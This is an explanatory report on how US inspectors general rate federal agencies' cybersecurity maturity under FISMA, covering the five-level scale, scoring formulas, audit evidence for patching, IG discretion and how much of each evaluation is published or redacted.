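# Inspector General Cybersecurity Maturity Ratings under FISMA, and Whether They Would Suit Frontier AI Developers

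## What are the inspector general ratings, and why do they exist?

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 act with the same initials, requires every US federal agency to have an independent evaluator judge its computer security once a year. If the agency has an inspector general (IG), an independent watchdog inside the agency, the IG does the evaluation. The IG grades the security program on a scale from 1 to 5 and then declares the whole program "effective" or "not effective". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the questions and the scale, and sends Congress a summary of the results.

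The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs Medicare and Medicaid, has failed to earn an "effective" rating for six years in a row. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, working on behalf of the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), rated HHS's information security program "not effective" for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026).

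The verdict means that HHS fell short of Level 4, OMB's threshold for "effective", in each of the six areas the auditors graded. Ernst & Young put the department at Level 3 on the 20 core metrics, which IGs assess every year, and at Level 1 on five supplemental metrics, which OMB added for 2025. The firm judged the department's security program, meaning its written rules, the routines staff use to carry them out, and the records showing that they did, so the verdict does not mean that anyone broke in.

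The auditors tested 25 systems to reach that judgment, five in each of five divisions. HHS OIG reported that four of the divisions could not show that staff had tracked and fixed the dangerous software flaws in the auditors' sample within 30 days, and that one division did not require login methods that resist phishing. Some of the shortfall was a lack of evidence that work had been done. The auditors wrote that a reorganization begun in March 2025 had impaired HHS's ability to demonstrate that staff had performed key security functions on some systems. Readers cannot tell from the two-word verdict alone whether the work was not done or just could not be documented.

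HHS's run of six misses also needs careful interpretation, because the number of metrics IGs answered changed over the period. They answered 52 in 2020, 57 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 40 in 2023, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the IGs' joint body. In 2025 they answered 25. Bad luck with one set of questions is therefore an unlikely explanation for the misses, but the department may well have improved between evaluations. HHS is not an outlier, either. For fiscal year 2020, IGs found effective programs at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies, according to *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

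### What Congress requires

Section 3555 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the evaluator to test security policies, procedures and practices on a "representative subset" of the agency's information systems, and to assess how effective they are for the agency as a whole. The section does not say how many systems make a representative subset or define "effective", and the law sets no maturity levels. The authority for the five-level scale comes from a later subsection, which directs OMB to ensure that evaluators have guidance and to consult CIGIE and others on it. OMB can therefore change the questions, the rating calculation or the scale without a new act of Congress. It has changed the questions often and the calculation at least once.

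An IG may do the evaluation or choose an outside auditor to do it, and either may build on existing audits. If an agency has no IG, the agency head must hire an outside auditor.

National security systems, roughly those that serve intelligence, military command and weapons, follow a different rule. Only an entity that the agency head designates may evaluate them, and OMB receives just a summary and an assessment of that part. The head may name the IG but need not. On the most sensitive systems, then, the evaluated agency picks its own evaluator, which is a weaker kind of independence than the ordinary route offers. (For every system, Congress also told agencies and evaluators to protect details whose disclosure could harm security.)

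### Who does what

The agency head is legally responsible for protecting the agency's information. The chief information officer (CIO) oversees the agency's technology and reports figures on its security, known as the CIO metrics. These figures are self-reported, and the IG's ratings are separate from them.

Many IGs hire an outside firm to perform the evaluation. The Social Security Administration (SSA) OIG hired Ernst & Young for 2025, alongside the agency's financial statement audit, and the firm reached the same verdict as at HHS. Williams Adley assessed the Department of Education, according to Department of Education OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Audit* (2025).

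An IG rating can be an accounting firm's opinion that the IG commissioned and reviewed but did not adopt. For example, the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council is a small federal body with no network servers, whose staff work on stand-alone laptops over a leased wireless connection. It faces the same 25 questions as HHS, and the firm RMA Associates found its program effective for 2026. In the cover letter to Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the IG's office wrote that it had reviewed RMA's report and documents, but not in order to reach its own conclusion about effectiveness, and that RMA was responsible for the conclusions.

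OMB decides what IGs must report. It writes the metrics with CIGIE, so IGs help write the metrics they use to grade agencies. The councils of federal CIOs and security chiefs, whose programs the IGs grade, comment on the drafts. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) collects the answers for OMB and can direct agencies to deal with particular threats. One of its components, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), does much of the department's work with civilian agencies and also publishes the metrics. Congress requires GAO to report periodically on the agencies' security and on how they carry out the act, and allows it to give IGs technical help, including with tests.

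### CyberScope and the yearly calendar

IGs file their ratings in CyberScope, a reporting application that DHS built and maintains. They enter a level for each metric, add a written comment for any metric below Level 4, and explain their overall verdict. According to CIGIE, CyberScope held results for 84 agencies in 2023, the 24 largest and 60 small or independent ones.

For the 2025 cycle, stakeholders received a first draft of the metrics on 5 February 2025. The final version is dated 3 April, and IGs had to file by 1 August, according to CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), so evaluators had less than four months with the final questions. The 2016 deadline was 10 November, according to DHS's *FY 2016 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics*. OMB uses a summer deadline to give agencies more time to include repairs in their budget requests.

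OMB later summarizes the results for Congress. The IGs publish their own reports on different dates. Education's report is dated 29 July 2025, three days before the filing deadline, and the HHS report followed in March 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. A newly published rating can therefore describe security as it was a year or more earlier.

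OMB and CIGIE had planned to rework the metrics for 2026. Treasury OIG noted that on 17 March 2026 they told IGs to use the 2025 set again. RMA's evaluation of the Gulf Coast council covered the twelve months to 31 March 2026, so the instruction came two weeks before that period ended.

### From yes/no questions to a scale

Under the 2002 act (*44 USC 3545*), evaluators already had to test the effectiveness of policies on a subset of systems, much as they do now. They then used the results to assess compliance with the act and with related policies and standards. In 2014 Congress replaced that compliance assessment with an assessment of effectiveness.

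CIGIE describes this small edit as the key change for IGs, because until then they had mostly answered yes/no questions about compliance. One question was whether the agency had given its staff security awareness training. A "yes" could mean a serious course or ten minutes of slides, and CIGIE concluded that such answers made it hard to judge effectiveness consistently.

The IGs' council, OMB, DHS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards, responded with a maturity model, a scale for how firmly an organization has established a practice. The idea comes from software. In 1986, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing a framework for judging how well organizations build programs. Watts Humphrey, who worked on its five levels, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*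 that his team had a list of 100 things a good developer ought to do. He said they kept the model fairly abstract because they did not want government buyers telling people how to plan.

The federal version was introduced one area at a time. On 19 June 2015, nearly eight months after that year's questions were first released, DHS added a maturity model for continuous monitoring (ongoing awareness of threats and weaknesses) to its *FY 2015 Inspector General Federal Information Security Modernization Act Reporting Metrics* (2015). This early model applied its five levels to people, processes and technology (NIST slides, 2016). Incident response followed in 2016, when the metrics also adopted the five functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The *FY 2016 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* already equated Level 4 with an effective program, "all things being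 equal".

By 2017 the scale covered every domain, or group of related metrics. OMB and CIGIE have kept the five levels since then but changed what IGs grade. They added supply chain risk in 2021, a fixed yearly core of 20 metrics in 2022, and a sixth function, govern, in 2025.

### The five levels and the six functions

The table explains each of OMB's definitions in plain words, using the example of an agency that has to close the computer accounts of people who leave.

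| Level | Meaning | Closing leavers' accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy, and staff react case by case. | Someone closes the account if they remember. |
| 2. Defined | The agency has a written policy, but staff do not follow it consistently. | The rule is "within one day", and some offices ignore it. |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy throughout, but the agency lacks measures of how well it works. | Every office closes accounts, and nobody knows how quickly. |
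| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency gathers such measures across the organization and makes changes in response. | The agency tracks closing times everywhere and deals with the slow offices. |
| 5. Optimized | The practice runs as a matter of course, and the agency regularly updates it as threats, technology and its mission change. | The personnel system closes accounts automatically, and the agency revises the rule when attackers change methods. |

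A program usually has to reach Level 4 to be rated effective, and the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is measurement. An agency could close every account within the hour and stay at Level 3 because it keeps no figures. Under NIST's definition, which CISA reproduces beside the scale, a control is effective when it works as intended and produces the desired outcome. By setting the threshold at Level 4, OMB in effect assumes that the agencies that measure their controls are the ones whose controls work. An IG who disagrees in a particular case may call a program effective below Level 4.

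IGs assign a level to each metric, then average those levels to help judge ten domains and the six broader functions that group them. The last column of the table below shows the levels Ernst & Young gave HHS for 2025, which HHS OIG published.

| Function | Purpose | Closing leavers' accounts | HHS, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Set the strategy, rules and responsibilities for security risk, including risk from suppliers | Decide who must close accounts and how much delay is tolerable | Level 1 for governance, Level 2 for suppliers |
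| Identify | Know which systems, equipment and data the agency has, and the risks to them | Keep a full list of accounts | Level 2 |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Close the account | Level 2 |
| Detect | Notice security events in time | Spot a login by someone who has left | Level 3 |
| Respond | Contain an attack | Lock the intruder out and trace what they touched | Level 3 |
| Recover | Restore what the attack damaged | Bring back files from a backup | Level 3 |

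HHS received its lowest rating in governance, based on three questions that were new that year. Three of the five divisions had no defined process for describing their current and target states of security. The department had also left the risks of its reorganization out of its existing risk management.

HHS accepted seven of the auditors' ten recommendations. One of the three it rejected concerned business impact analyses, which an organization uses to decide what to restore first after a failure. The CIO's office argued that the individual divisions are responsible for this work. The auditors agreed but kept the recommendation because department policy required the analyses, some had not been done, and the department was responsible for checking on the divisions.

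## How does an auditor turn evidence into a rating?

Patching, which four of the five HHS divisions could not show they had done on time, has its own core metric, Metric 15. It covers "flaw remediation", meaning how an agency finds known weaknesses in its software and installs the fixes. Agencies tend to do badly on it. In CIGIE's review of the 2020 to 2023 ratings, it was the second-lowest-rated core metric for 2022 and still among the ten lowest of all metrics in 2023.

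The wording of each level comes from OMB's metrics. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025) suggests evidence to collect and tests to run. IGs do not have to follow it, and CIGIE says its lists are incomplete and may not fit every situation.

### Patching at each level

The table puts OMB's requirements, as CISA published them in April 2025, next to the evidence that CIGIE suggests.

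| Level | What the agency does | Evidence for the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ad hoc | It has not written and circulated a patching policy that includes mobile devices. | None suggested |
| 2. Defined | It has a policy for finding, reporting and correcting flaws, for testing updates first, and for installing them by deadlines that the agency sets. | Policies on patching, system settings and staff's own devices |
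| 3. Consistently implemented | It follows the policy throughout, fixes critical flaws within 30 days, uses lessons learned to improve the policy, and runs only supported versions of its most critical software. | Scans listing every device on the network, scans from before and after an update, patch reports, a demonstration of the scanning tool |
| 4. Managed and measurable | It manages patching centrally, automates it for operating systems where it safely can, and tracks how well patching works, using accurate and reproducible data. | Proof of the automation, turnaround figures that reach the right managers, proof that staff set priorities by risk |
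| 5. Optimized | It automates patching for applications and network devices too, and analyzes software code more deeply. | Proof of the wider automation, links between patching, monitoring and incident response |

For Level 2, auditors mostly review documents, so an agency could reach it without installing any patches. The auditors check that the policy covers everything with a network address, from servers to printers and phones, and that its scope matches the inventories the agency presents for other metrics.

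Testing begins at Level 3. CIGIE suggests that auditors watch staff use the scanning tool, check its settings, and compare a scan from before an update with one from after it. The earlier scan shows a flaw on a machine, and the later one shows whether the flaw has gone. CIGIE also gives auditors a list of time limits to check, most of them from DHS directives:

- Staff search the network for devices every 7 days.
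- Staff scan for flaws every 14 days, giving the tool a login so that it can see inside each device.
- Staff update the scanner's list of known flaws at least every 24 hours.
- Staff fix flaws that attackers are known to have used, which CISA keeps in a catalog, within two weeks. For flaws from 2021 or earlier the limit is six months.
- Staff fix critical flaws within 15 days and high-severity flaws within 30 days, or have a plan for the open ones that a senior official has approved.

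CIGIE's guide sets a 15-day limit for fixing critical flaws, while OMB's metric gives agencies 30 days. An agency that takes 20 days therefore meets OMB's metric but misses the guide's limit. However, an agency can leave a critical flaw open past the deadline and still satisfy the auditor if a senior official has approved a plan.

For Level 4, the auditor tests the agency's own measurements. If an agency reports that it patched 96 percent of its computers on time last quarter, CIGIE wants auditors to confirm that the figure is accurate, covers every device on the network, and can be reproduced. The agency should also compare scans over time to notice when an office keeps missing deadlines.

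CIGIE mentions the results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) and red-team exercises (simulations of a real attacker) as possible evidence for some metrics. It also encourages IGs to accept live demonstrations, and data on faster responses or fewer incidents, when documents alone give an incomplete picture. But none of this is required, and an agency can reach even Level 5 on patching without anyone having tried to break in.

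### How much auditors test in practice

EPA OIG rated the EPA's patching at Level 4 for 2025, explaining that the EPA had earned Level 4 the year before and had made no major changes to the relevant processes. EPA OIG did not mention any new scan or sample in that explanation.

OMB allows IGs to rely on past evaluations, and encourages it where results have varied little from year to year. This seems a weak basis for rating patching, because new flaws appear all the time and an agency can fall behind on fixing them without changing any process. In July 2023, EPA OIG itself reported that the EPA tracked and fixed vulnerabilities inconsistently. The agency may well have solved the problem by 2024, but the 2025 rating adds little evidence about whether it did.

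The number of systems that auditors examine also varies widely. For the metrics that require examining individual systems, EPA OIG chose one, the network that connects the agency internally and to the outside world. Ernst & Young tested 25 at HHS. According to Treasury OIG, RMA tested all of the Gulf Coast council's administrative controls, which is feasible because the council runs on a group of laptops. Outside providers were responsible for the council's application controls, so for those RMA relied on service agreements and, for a provider based at Treasury, on a separate report about the provider's controls.

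When auditors cannot get the evidence, as happened with some HHS systems after the department's reorganization, CIGIE advises IGs to document the limitation and explain in CyberScope how it affected their ability to judge the program.

### What Level 4 means

A Level 4 rating on patching means the agency measures how well it patches and acts on the measurements. This is useful because an auditor sees a sample once a year, while an agency that tracks its own figures can catch an office that is failing to patch within weeks.

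The rating does not mean that a given attacker would fail, because OMB's metric does not specify which attackers an agency must be able to stop. An intruder could exploit a critical flaw three days after the patch comes out, well within the 30 days that OMB allows for installing it, and no patch exists for a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered.

Level 4 also requires automatic patching only for operating systems, so an agency may patch its network equipment by hand as long as it does so on time. Yet network equipment is a significant target. The criteria that RMA applied in 2026, as Treasury OIG published them, include DHS emergency directives about products from F5, Cisco and Ivanti, which make equipment or software that connects networks.

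A small experiment at the EPA shows that a Level 4 rating doesn't guarantee that a control works. EPA OIG tested the agency's data loss prevention tool, which is supposed to stop sensitive information from leaving by email. After telling EPA staff about the test, it sent four emails containing invented personal data from an EPA address to an outside one. The tool blocked one email, which contained obviously fake entries such as a social security number of all 1s. The other three got out, including one with some of the same fake numbers in an attachment. The tool's vendor explained that the software blocks a number only if it also detects a keyword such as "SSN".

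EPA OIG nevertheless gave Level 4 to the question under which it reported this test, and to the EPA's security program as a whole. Four emails are a small sample, and EPA OIG ran the test to meet a separate legal duty to review privacy practices. The leaks are also compatible with Level 4 in principle, since an agency can measure a control that often fails. But the EPA did not regularly check whether the tool worked, which is harder to reconcile with the rating because such checks are part of OMB's definition of Level 4.

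### From metric levels to a verdict

Until 2022 IGs combined the levels of a domain's metrics by taking the mode, the level that occurs most often. CIGIE gives the example of a domain with seven metrics, three at Level 2 and four at Level 4. The mode is 4, so the domain was at Level 4. The average is lower:

(3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 7 = 3.14

The mode does not reflect how weak the minority is. If the three weaker metrics had been at Level 1, the domain would still have been at Level 4. A change in one metric can also shift the mode sharply. If one of the four stronger metrics had been at Level 2, the domain would have fallen from Level 4 to Level 2, while the average would have fallen from 3.14 to 2.86.

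IGs used to combine function ratings in the same way. If the five functions were at Levels 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, the program was rated Level 4 because most functions were at that level, and it counted as effective. Since 2023 IGs have taken the average, which is 3.6 in this example. OMB does not round the average automatically and has set no cut-off between 3 and 4 for counting a program as effective. The IG therefore often has to decide whether the program is effective, whereas the old formula determined this unless the IG overrode it.

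OMB and CIGIE changed the rule after analyzing earlier ratings and finding that averages came closer than modes to the maturity levels that IGs had assessed. Matching the IGs' judgment is a sensible reason for the change, but it does not show whether a higher average goes with better security.

Averages aren't rounded automatically, so organizations have adopted their own conventions. CIGIE rounded up decimals of 0.5 or more in its government-wide tables, so the large agencies' average of 3.58 for the respond function became Level 4. RMA dropped the decimals in 2026, so a function averaging 3.67 became Level 3.

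The averaging also gives metrics different weights. IGs average the six functions to score the program, but the 20 core metrics are divided unevenly among them. Protect has eight, identify has five, detect, respond and recover have two each, and govern has only one, on risks from suppliers. If each function's score is the plain average of its core metrics, as in RMA's calculation, then patching, a protect metric, makes up one-eighth of one-sixth of the overall core score, or about 2 percent. Raising patching from Level 1 to Level 5 would add 0.08 to an agency's overall score, while improving by a single level on supplier risk would add 0.17.

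### The weighted pilot of 2025

In 2025 OMB and CIGIE piloted a formula that gives some metrics more weight. A working group on the CIO metrics had pointed out that some practices depend on others. For example, an agency cannot patch a computer it does not know it has. CyberScope calculated the weighted score in the background, and IGs did nothing extra.

OMB and CIGIE chose eight "foundational" metrics, which CISA lists. Three concern governance. Four concern inventories, of systems, hardware, software and data. The eighth concerns business impact analyses, the subject of one of the recommendations that HHS rejected. Patching is not among them. The formula combines the average of these eight with the average of the remaining core metrics:

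((foundational × 2) + (remaining core × 1)) / 3

Four of the eight foundational metrics are core metrics, which leaves 16 other core metrics. Suppose an agency is at Level 3 on all eight foundational metrics and at Level 4 on the other 16. The plain average of the 24 is (8 × 3 + 16 × 4) / 24 = 3.67. The weighted score is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 3 = 3.33. If the agency is instead at Level 4 on the foundational metrics and Level 3 on the others, the plain average is 3.33 and the weighted score is 3.67.

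The "× 2" gives the foundational average twice the weight of the other average. The foundational average also comes from half as many metrics, so each foundational metric counts four times as much as each of the others. The calculation leaves out one supplemental metric, on monitoring the condition of all the agency's equipment, because it is neither foundational nor core.

As an example, EPA OIG's published ratings put 19 of the 25 metrics at Level 4 and six below it. Three of those six are foundational: the system and software inventories, both at Level 2, and the hardware inventory, at Level 3. The EPA therefore averages 3.38 on the foundational metrics and 3.81 on the remaining core metrics. The pilot formula would give it a weighted score of 3.52, against a plain average of 3.67 for the same 24 metrics. That reduction of 0.15 seems a reasonable penalty for not having a reliable list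 of what it owns. Patching would still count for only about 2 percent of the score.

### The IG's discretion

An IG can call a program effective below Level 4 only if that verdict fits the agency's established risk profile. OMB tells IGs to weigh the agency's mission, resources and challenges, as both the IG and the agency see them. They should also consider the results of other audits and security tests, the agency's progress on earlier recommendations, and the security incidents it reported during the year.

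An IG's discretion can make the standard looser or stricter, and CIGIE gives an example of each. A small agency with a narrow mission and simple systems might justify a lower level because reaching a higher one would cost more than it was worth. For a large intelligence agency, an IG might decide that only Level 5 is acceptable.

IGs must comment on metrics they rate below Level 4. CIGIE advises them to state what Level 4 requires and where the agency falls short. They should also explain their ratings for each domain and function. OMB wants the comments to cover the agency's risk appetite (how much risk its leaders are willing to accept) and any compensating controls (safeguards that make up for a missing one). IGs do not have to comment on metrics they rate Level 4 or 5, so the written record may contain the least explanation for the ratings most favorable to the agency.

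Official examples do not set a clear cutoff between effective and not effective. CIGIE suggests that an IG might find a program effective with a core average of 3.4 and a supplemental average of 3.7, if the agency had made progress on its outstanding weaknesses. In OMB's illustration, which CISA published, the IG finds an imaginary agency's recover function not effective at 3.4 and its identify function effective at 3.6. OMB describes the illustration as a reference point and otherwise leaves ratings to professional judgment.

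Auditors do not always explain a rating well, even when they give a written reason. EPA OIG graded the five core metrics in the EPA's identify function at Levels 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4, which average 3.0. Including the one supplemental metric, at Level 4, raises the average to 3.17. EPA OIG rated the whole function at Level 4 and gave the calculated average as its reason. It had the authority to rate the function above the average, but the average cannot be the reason for doing so. Level 4 was the most common of the six ratings, so the old mode rule would have produced the same result.

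EPA OIG also decided not to test anything above Level 4. This would have made little difference under the mode rule, since Level 4 was enough. With averages, the EPA could reach 4.0 only by getting Level 4 on every metric, because it could not earn a 5 to offset a 3.

### The rules in 2026

OMB and CIGIE had planned to apply the lessons of the pilot to the scoring in 2026, check all the metrics against the latest version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and consider adding metrics on zero trust, an approach in which a system does not trust a user or device just because it is already on the network. Instead, they told IGs to reuse the 2025 set, so the 20 core metrics and five supplemental ones stayed the same.

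RMA's evaluation of the Gulf Coast council, which Treasury OIG published in August 2026, follows these rules. RMA used plain averages, so the weighted formula did not determine the council's score.

| Function | Core average | Supplemental average | Combined average | RMA's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 4 | 4.67 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Identify | 3.8 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Protect | 4.13 | None | 4.13 | 4 |
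| Detect | 4 | 5 | 4.33 | 4 |
| Respond | 3.5 | None | 3.5 | 3 |
| Recover | 3.5 | None | 3.5 | 3 |
| Whole program | 3.82 | 4.22 | 4 | 4 |

RMA found all six functions effective, including the three at Level 3. It rated the whole program Level 4, although OMB urges IGs to focus on the core metrics, and the council's average on those would be Level 3 with the decimals cut off. RMA said it had used its judgment, citing the council's simple setup of laptops and outside providers, the CIO's direct involvement in security decisions, and tests that found no exceptions. It also warned that the CIO alone oversees all of the council's technology, and suggested that the council consider adding staff.

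The council stayed at Level 3 for the respond function even though it rehearses its response in a yearly exercise and RMA found no fault with its controls. One reason is that the threshold for a higher rating depends on measurement. The council had no security incidents during the year, so RMA could not evaluate any figures on how well it handles them.

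## What is published, and what is kept back?

Treasury OIG published the Gulf Coast council's average for every function, along with RMA's reasons for finding the program effective. The Department of Justice (DOJ) OIG published far less about the accounting firm KPMG's evaluation of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for 2025, releasing only a summary, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Security Management Program* (2026). The summary reports that KPMG found weaknesses in four of the ten domains and made 12 recommendations, but it does not identify the domains, the recommendations or the maturity levels, or state whether the program was effective.

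Both offices were applying the same law, which leaves most of the choice to the evaluator.

### The law on withholding

Section 3555(f) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires agencies and evaluators to take "appropriate steps" to protect information that could harm security if made public. The protection must be "commensurate with the risk" and comply with other laws. The section does not list which parts of an evaluation count as sensitive or require anyone to review the evaluator's decision about what to withhold.

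DOJ OIG gave this duty as its reason for withholding the whole KPMG report. The IG's office at the Farm Credit Administration (FCA), which regulates a network of lenders to farmers, used much the same wording to explain the redactions in its published *2025 Evaluation of the Farm Credit Administration's Compliance* (2025). Redacting passages seems closer to "commensurate with the risk", because few reports are equally sensitive throughout. The FBI report may be an exception, but outsiders can't check.

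IGs also have a duty to publish. The Federal Trade Commission's Office of Inspector General said it would post a public version of its evaluation under section 420(b) of the Inspector General Act (FTC OIG, 2024). It redacted that version even though RMA had found the program effective and made no new recommendations, so redactions are not a sign that an agency did badly.

Anyone can request the missing parts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency can refuse only if one of the act's exemptions applies. NASA's IG relied on Exemption 7(E) when it redacted its evaluation for 2016, according to the notice that the news site SpaceRef reposted as *Final Memorandum, Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2017). The IG still published the score, which was 27 out of 100.

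Exemption 7(E) covers records "compiled for law enforcement purposes" whose release would disclose techniques, procedures or guidelines for investigations or prosecutions. The release must also be reasonably likely to help people get around the law, but courts disagree about when this condition applies. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, some courts do not require agencies to show such a risk when protecting techniques and procedures.

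A security audit can qualify as a law enforcement record, though it is not an obvious example. In *Levinthal v. Federal Election Commission* (2016), the journalist Dave Levinthal and his employer, the Center for Public Integrity, had asked the commission for a contractor's study of weaknesses in its computer systems. A federal judge in Washington reasoned that the commission investigates violations of campaign finance law, that it needs secure computers to do so, and that a study meant to secure them therefore serves law enforcement. He also accepted a sworn statement from the commission's CIO that the study was a "blueprint" of its networks.

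The requesters argued that the commission might have fixed the flaws by then, but the judge rejected this based on the CIO's statement. The same argument could be made about FISMA reports, which often come out many months after the tests, but the ruling suggests that an agency will not have to release them just because they are old.

However, the ruling supports withholding less strongly than it appears to. The requesters disputed only whether the study had a law enforcement purpose, so the judge treated the other conditions of Exemption 7(E) as conceded. His reasoning also depended on the commission's enforcement duties and might not apply to an agency with few such duties. Finally, the study described individual systems and their flaws, so the judge did not decide whether an agency could withhold a grade.

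The commission also invoked Exemption 5, which protects internal advice that comes before a decision. The requesters accepted that it applied and asked only for the parts the commission could safely separate out. They lost on that too. The Center for Public Integrity objected to the commission withholding all 44 pages of a study that cost $199,500. Exemption 5 would fit an IG's final verdict less well, because the verdict is itself a decision.

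### Who sees what

An evaluation produces several layers of information, from a two-word verdict to a list of unpatched machines. The table shows roughly how widely each layer is shared.

| Layer | Agency | OMB | Congress | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes, through OMB and GAO | Usually, but not for the Defense Department |
| Function and domain levels | Yes | Yes | Yes for functions at large civilian agencies | Usually |
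| Metric levels and comments | Yes | Yes, in CyberScope | If the IG publishes them or a committee obtains them | Sometimes |
| Written findings and recommendations | Yes | Only what the CyberScope comments cover, unless the IG shares the report | If the IG publishes them or a committee obtains them | Often, sometimes with passages blanked out |
| System names and technical vulnerabilities | Yes | As above | As above | Seldom |

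Disclosure rules are also stricter for national security systems. OMB receives only a summary of their evaluations and must protect sensitive details when it reports the results to Congress. Evaluations of systems under the Director of National Intelligence, and of certain military intelligence systems, may be given to Congress only through the appropriate oversight committees. Members outside those committees may therefore know no more about these evaluations than the public does.

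Congress required more openness in the annual reports that agencies write about themselves, which are separate from the IG's evaluation. An agency must submit its report in unclassified form and include as much there as practicable, though it may attach a classified annex. These reports cover security incidents in some detail, including whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time.

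An attacker can do little with the verdict but a lot with the name of a system and its known flaw. IGs disagree about how much of the detail in between to publish. EPA OIG published the level of all 25 metrics and the reason its test emails got past the EPA's filter, a detail that could help an employee who wanted to send personal data out. FCA OIG redacted its recommendations.

### Four reports compared

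HHS, the FCA and CIGIE have published evaluations nearly in full, but only a summary of the FBI's is public. Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General* (2026) covers CIGIE itself.

| | HHS, 2025 | FCA, 2025 | CIGIE, 2026 | FBI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Published report | Report with passages blanked out | Report marked "For Official Use Only" | Summary only |
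| Verdict | Not effective | Effective | Effective | Not public |
| Levels | All six functions | All six functions and ten domains | All six functions | Not public |
| Weaknesses | Described | Subject areas public, key sentences blanked out | None that affected the audit's objective | In four domains, which DOJ OIG does not name |
| Recommendations | Ten | Four, with the substance blanked out | None | 12, text withheld |
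| Agency's response | Accepted seven and rejected three | Agreed, with target dates public and planned fixes blanked out | Not applicable | Agreed with the findings |

HHS OIG published the fact that the department rejected the recommendation on business impact analyses, along with the department's reason, so readers can judge whether the auditors had the better case. People outside government can't do the same for the FBI.

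Despite its blanks, the FCA report is useful because it gives all the maturity levels, not only the overall verdict. FCA OIG called the program effective even though three of the agency's six functions (govern, identify and respond) were at Level 3, below OMB's usual threshold.

Readers can also guess from the surrounding text what the missing findings concern, but not how serious the problems are. One blank comes right after FCA OIG describes OMB's tiers for event logging, the recording of network activity for investigators to use after an attack. Another follows a sentence about a new metric on data inventories.

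The redactions skew the picture, however. FCA OIG published its lists of what the agency does well, including encryption, yearly penetration tests and weekly security briefings, but removed the sentences stating what the agency had failed to do. This is sensible because only the failures help an attacker, but it makes the agency look better in the public version than in the complete one.

The FBI summary has a different problem because its count of 12 recommendations does not show whether they address minor paperwork lapses or serious vulnerabilities. An earlier DOJ OIG summary of an FBI audit listed 10 recommendations and justified the withholding in the same words, so this is an established practice. The rise from 10 to 12 does not show that security got worse. The only real evidence about progress is KPMG's finding that the FBI still had vulnerabilities related to three recommendations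 from earlier audits.

DOJ OIG may not have been trying to reach a verdict on effectiveness. It described the required assessment as one of "compliance with FISMA", although Congress changed the requirement to an assessment of effectiveness in 2014. GAO publishes a rating for the Justice Department as a whole, but readers cannot tell from it how the FBI did.

Heavier redactions can remove the explanation for a bad result. At the State Department, the auditors Williams Adley found two major deficiencies, but most of the details were blacked out in the public version, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog*. Readers could still learn that the CIO was not in a position to ensure the security program worked.

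The DHS IG published Level 1 ratings for detecting and responding to attacks and blamed the department's decline on a recent management decision, HSToday reported. The public version redacted the decision itself. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it was sensitive, for instance because it left some systems unmonitored, or just embarrassing.

### Markings are a poor guide

CIGIE's audit is marked "For Official Use Only", which normally means that staff should not share a document freely. Yet CIGIE published it on its website, as it had the previous year's audit by Brown & Company. DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS' Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2019* (2020) carries the same marking, but the IG redacted the public version.

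A more striking case comes from the Defense Department's IG, whose office is now also called the Department of War (DoW) OIG after an executive order of September 2025. In June 2026 DoW OIG (2026) issued a summary of lessons from its reports on patching. The summary is marked for distribution only to federal employees and contractors, but it is on oversight.gov, the IGs' public website. Someone may have cleared these documents for release without removing the old markings, or posted them by mistake. Either way, researchers who assume that reports marked as restricted are unavailable will miss some that anyone can read.

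### The gaps

The largest gap in the public ratings is the Defense Department. It is one of the 24 biggest agencies, but GAO's comparisons cover only the other 23. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) excluded the department because its performance data were not public and its FISMA reports raised concerns about sensitivity. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) excluded it because the department had classified the information in its FISMA reports.

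The department's IG does publish some related work. On 16 July 2026 it announced an advisory with recommendations, *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). It warned that the results do not fully represent the requirements of each metric or the department's overall rating, so the advisory is not a sound basis for working out a grade.

Parts of the department disclose even less. The Defense Intelligence Agency's IG put its results in a classified report and published only a notice saying so, *Evaluation of DIA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2022).

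Inspectors general can still publish some findings about classified systems. DHS OIG once disclosed that the department was running 136 programs with expired security authorizations, some of them secret or top secret, according to Federal News Network. A total like that shows the size of a problem without identifying any of the programs.

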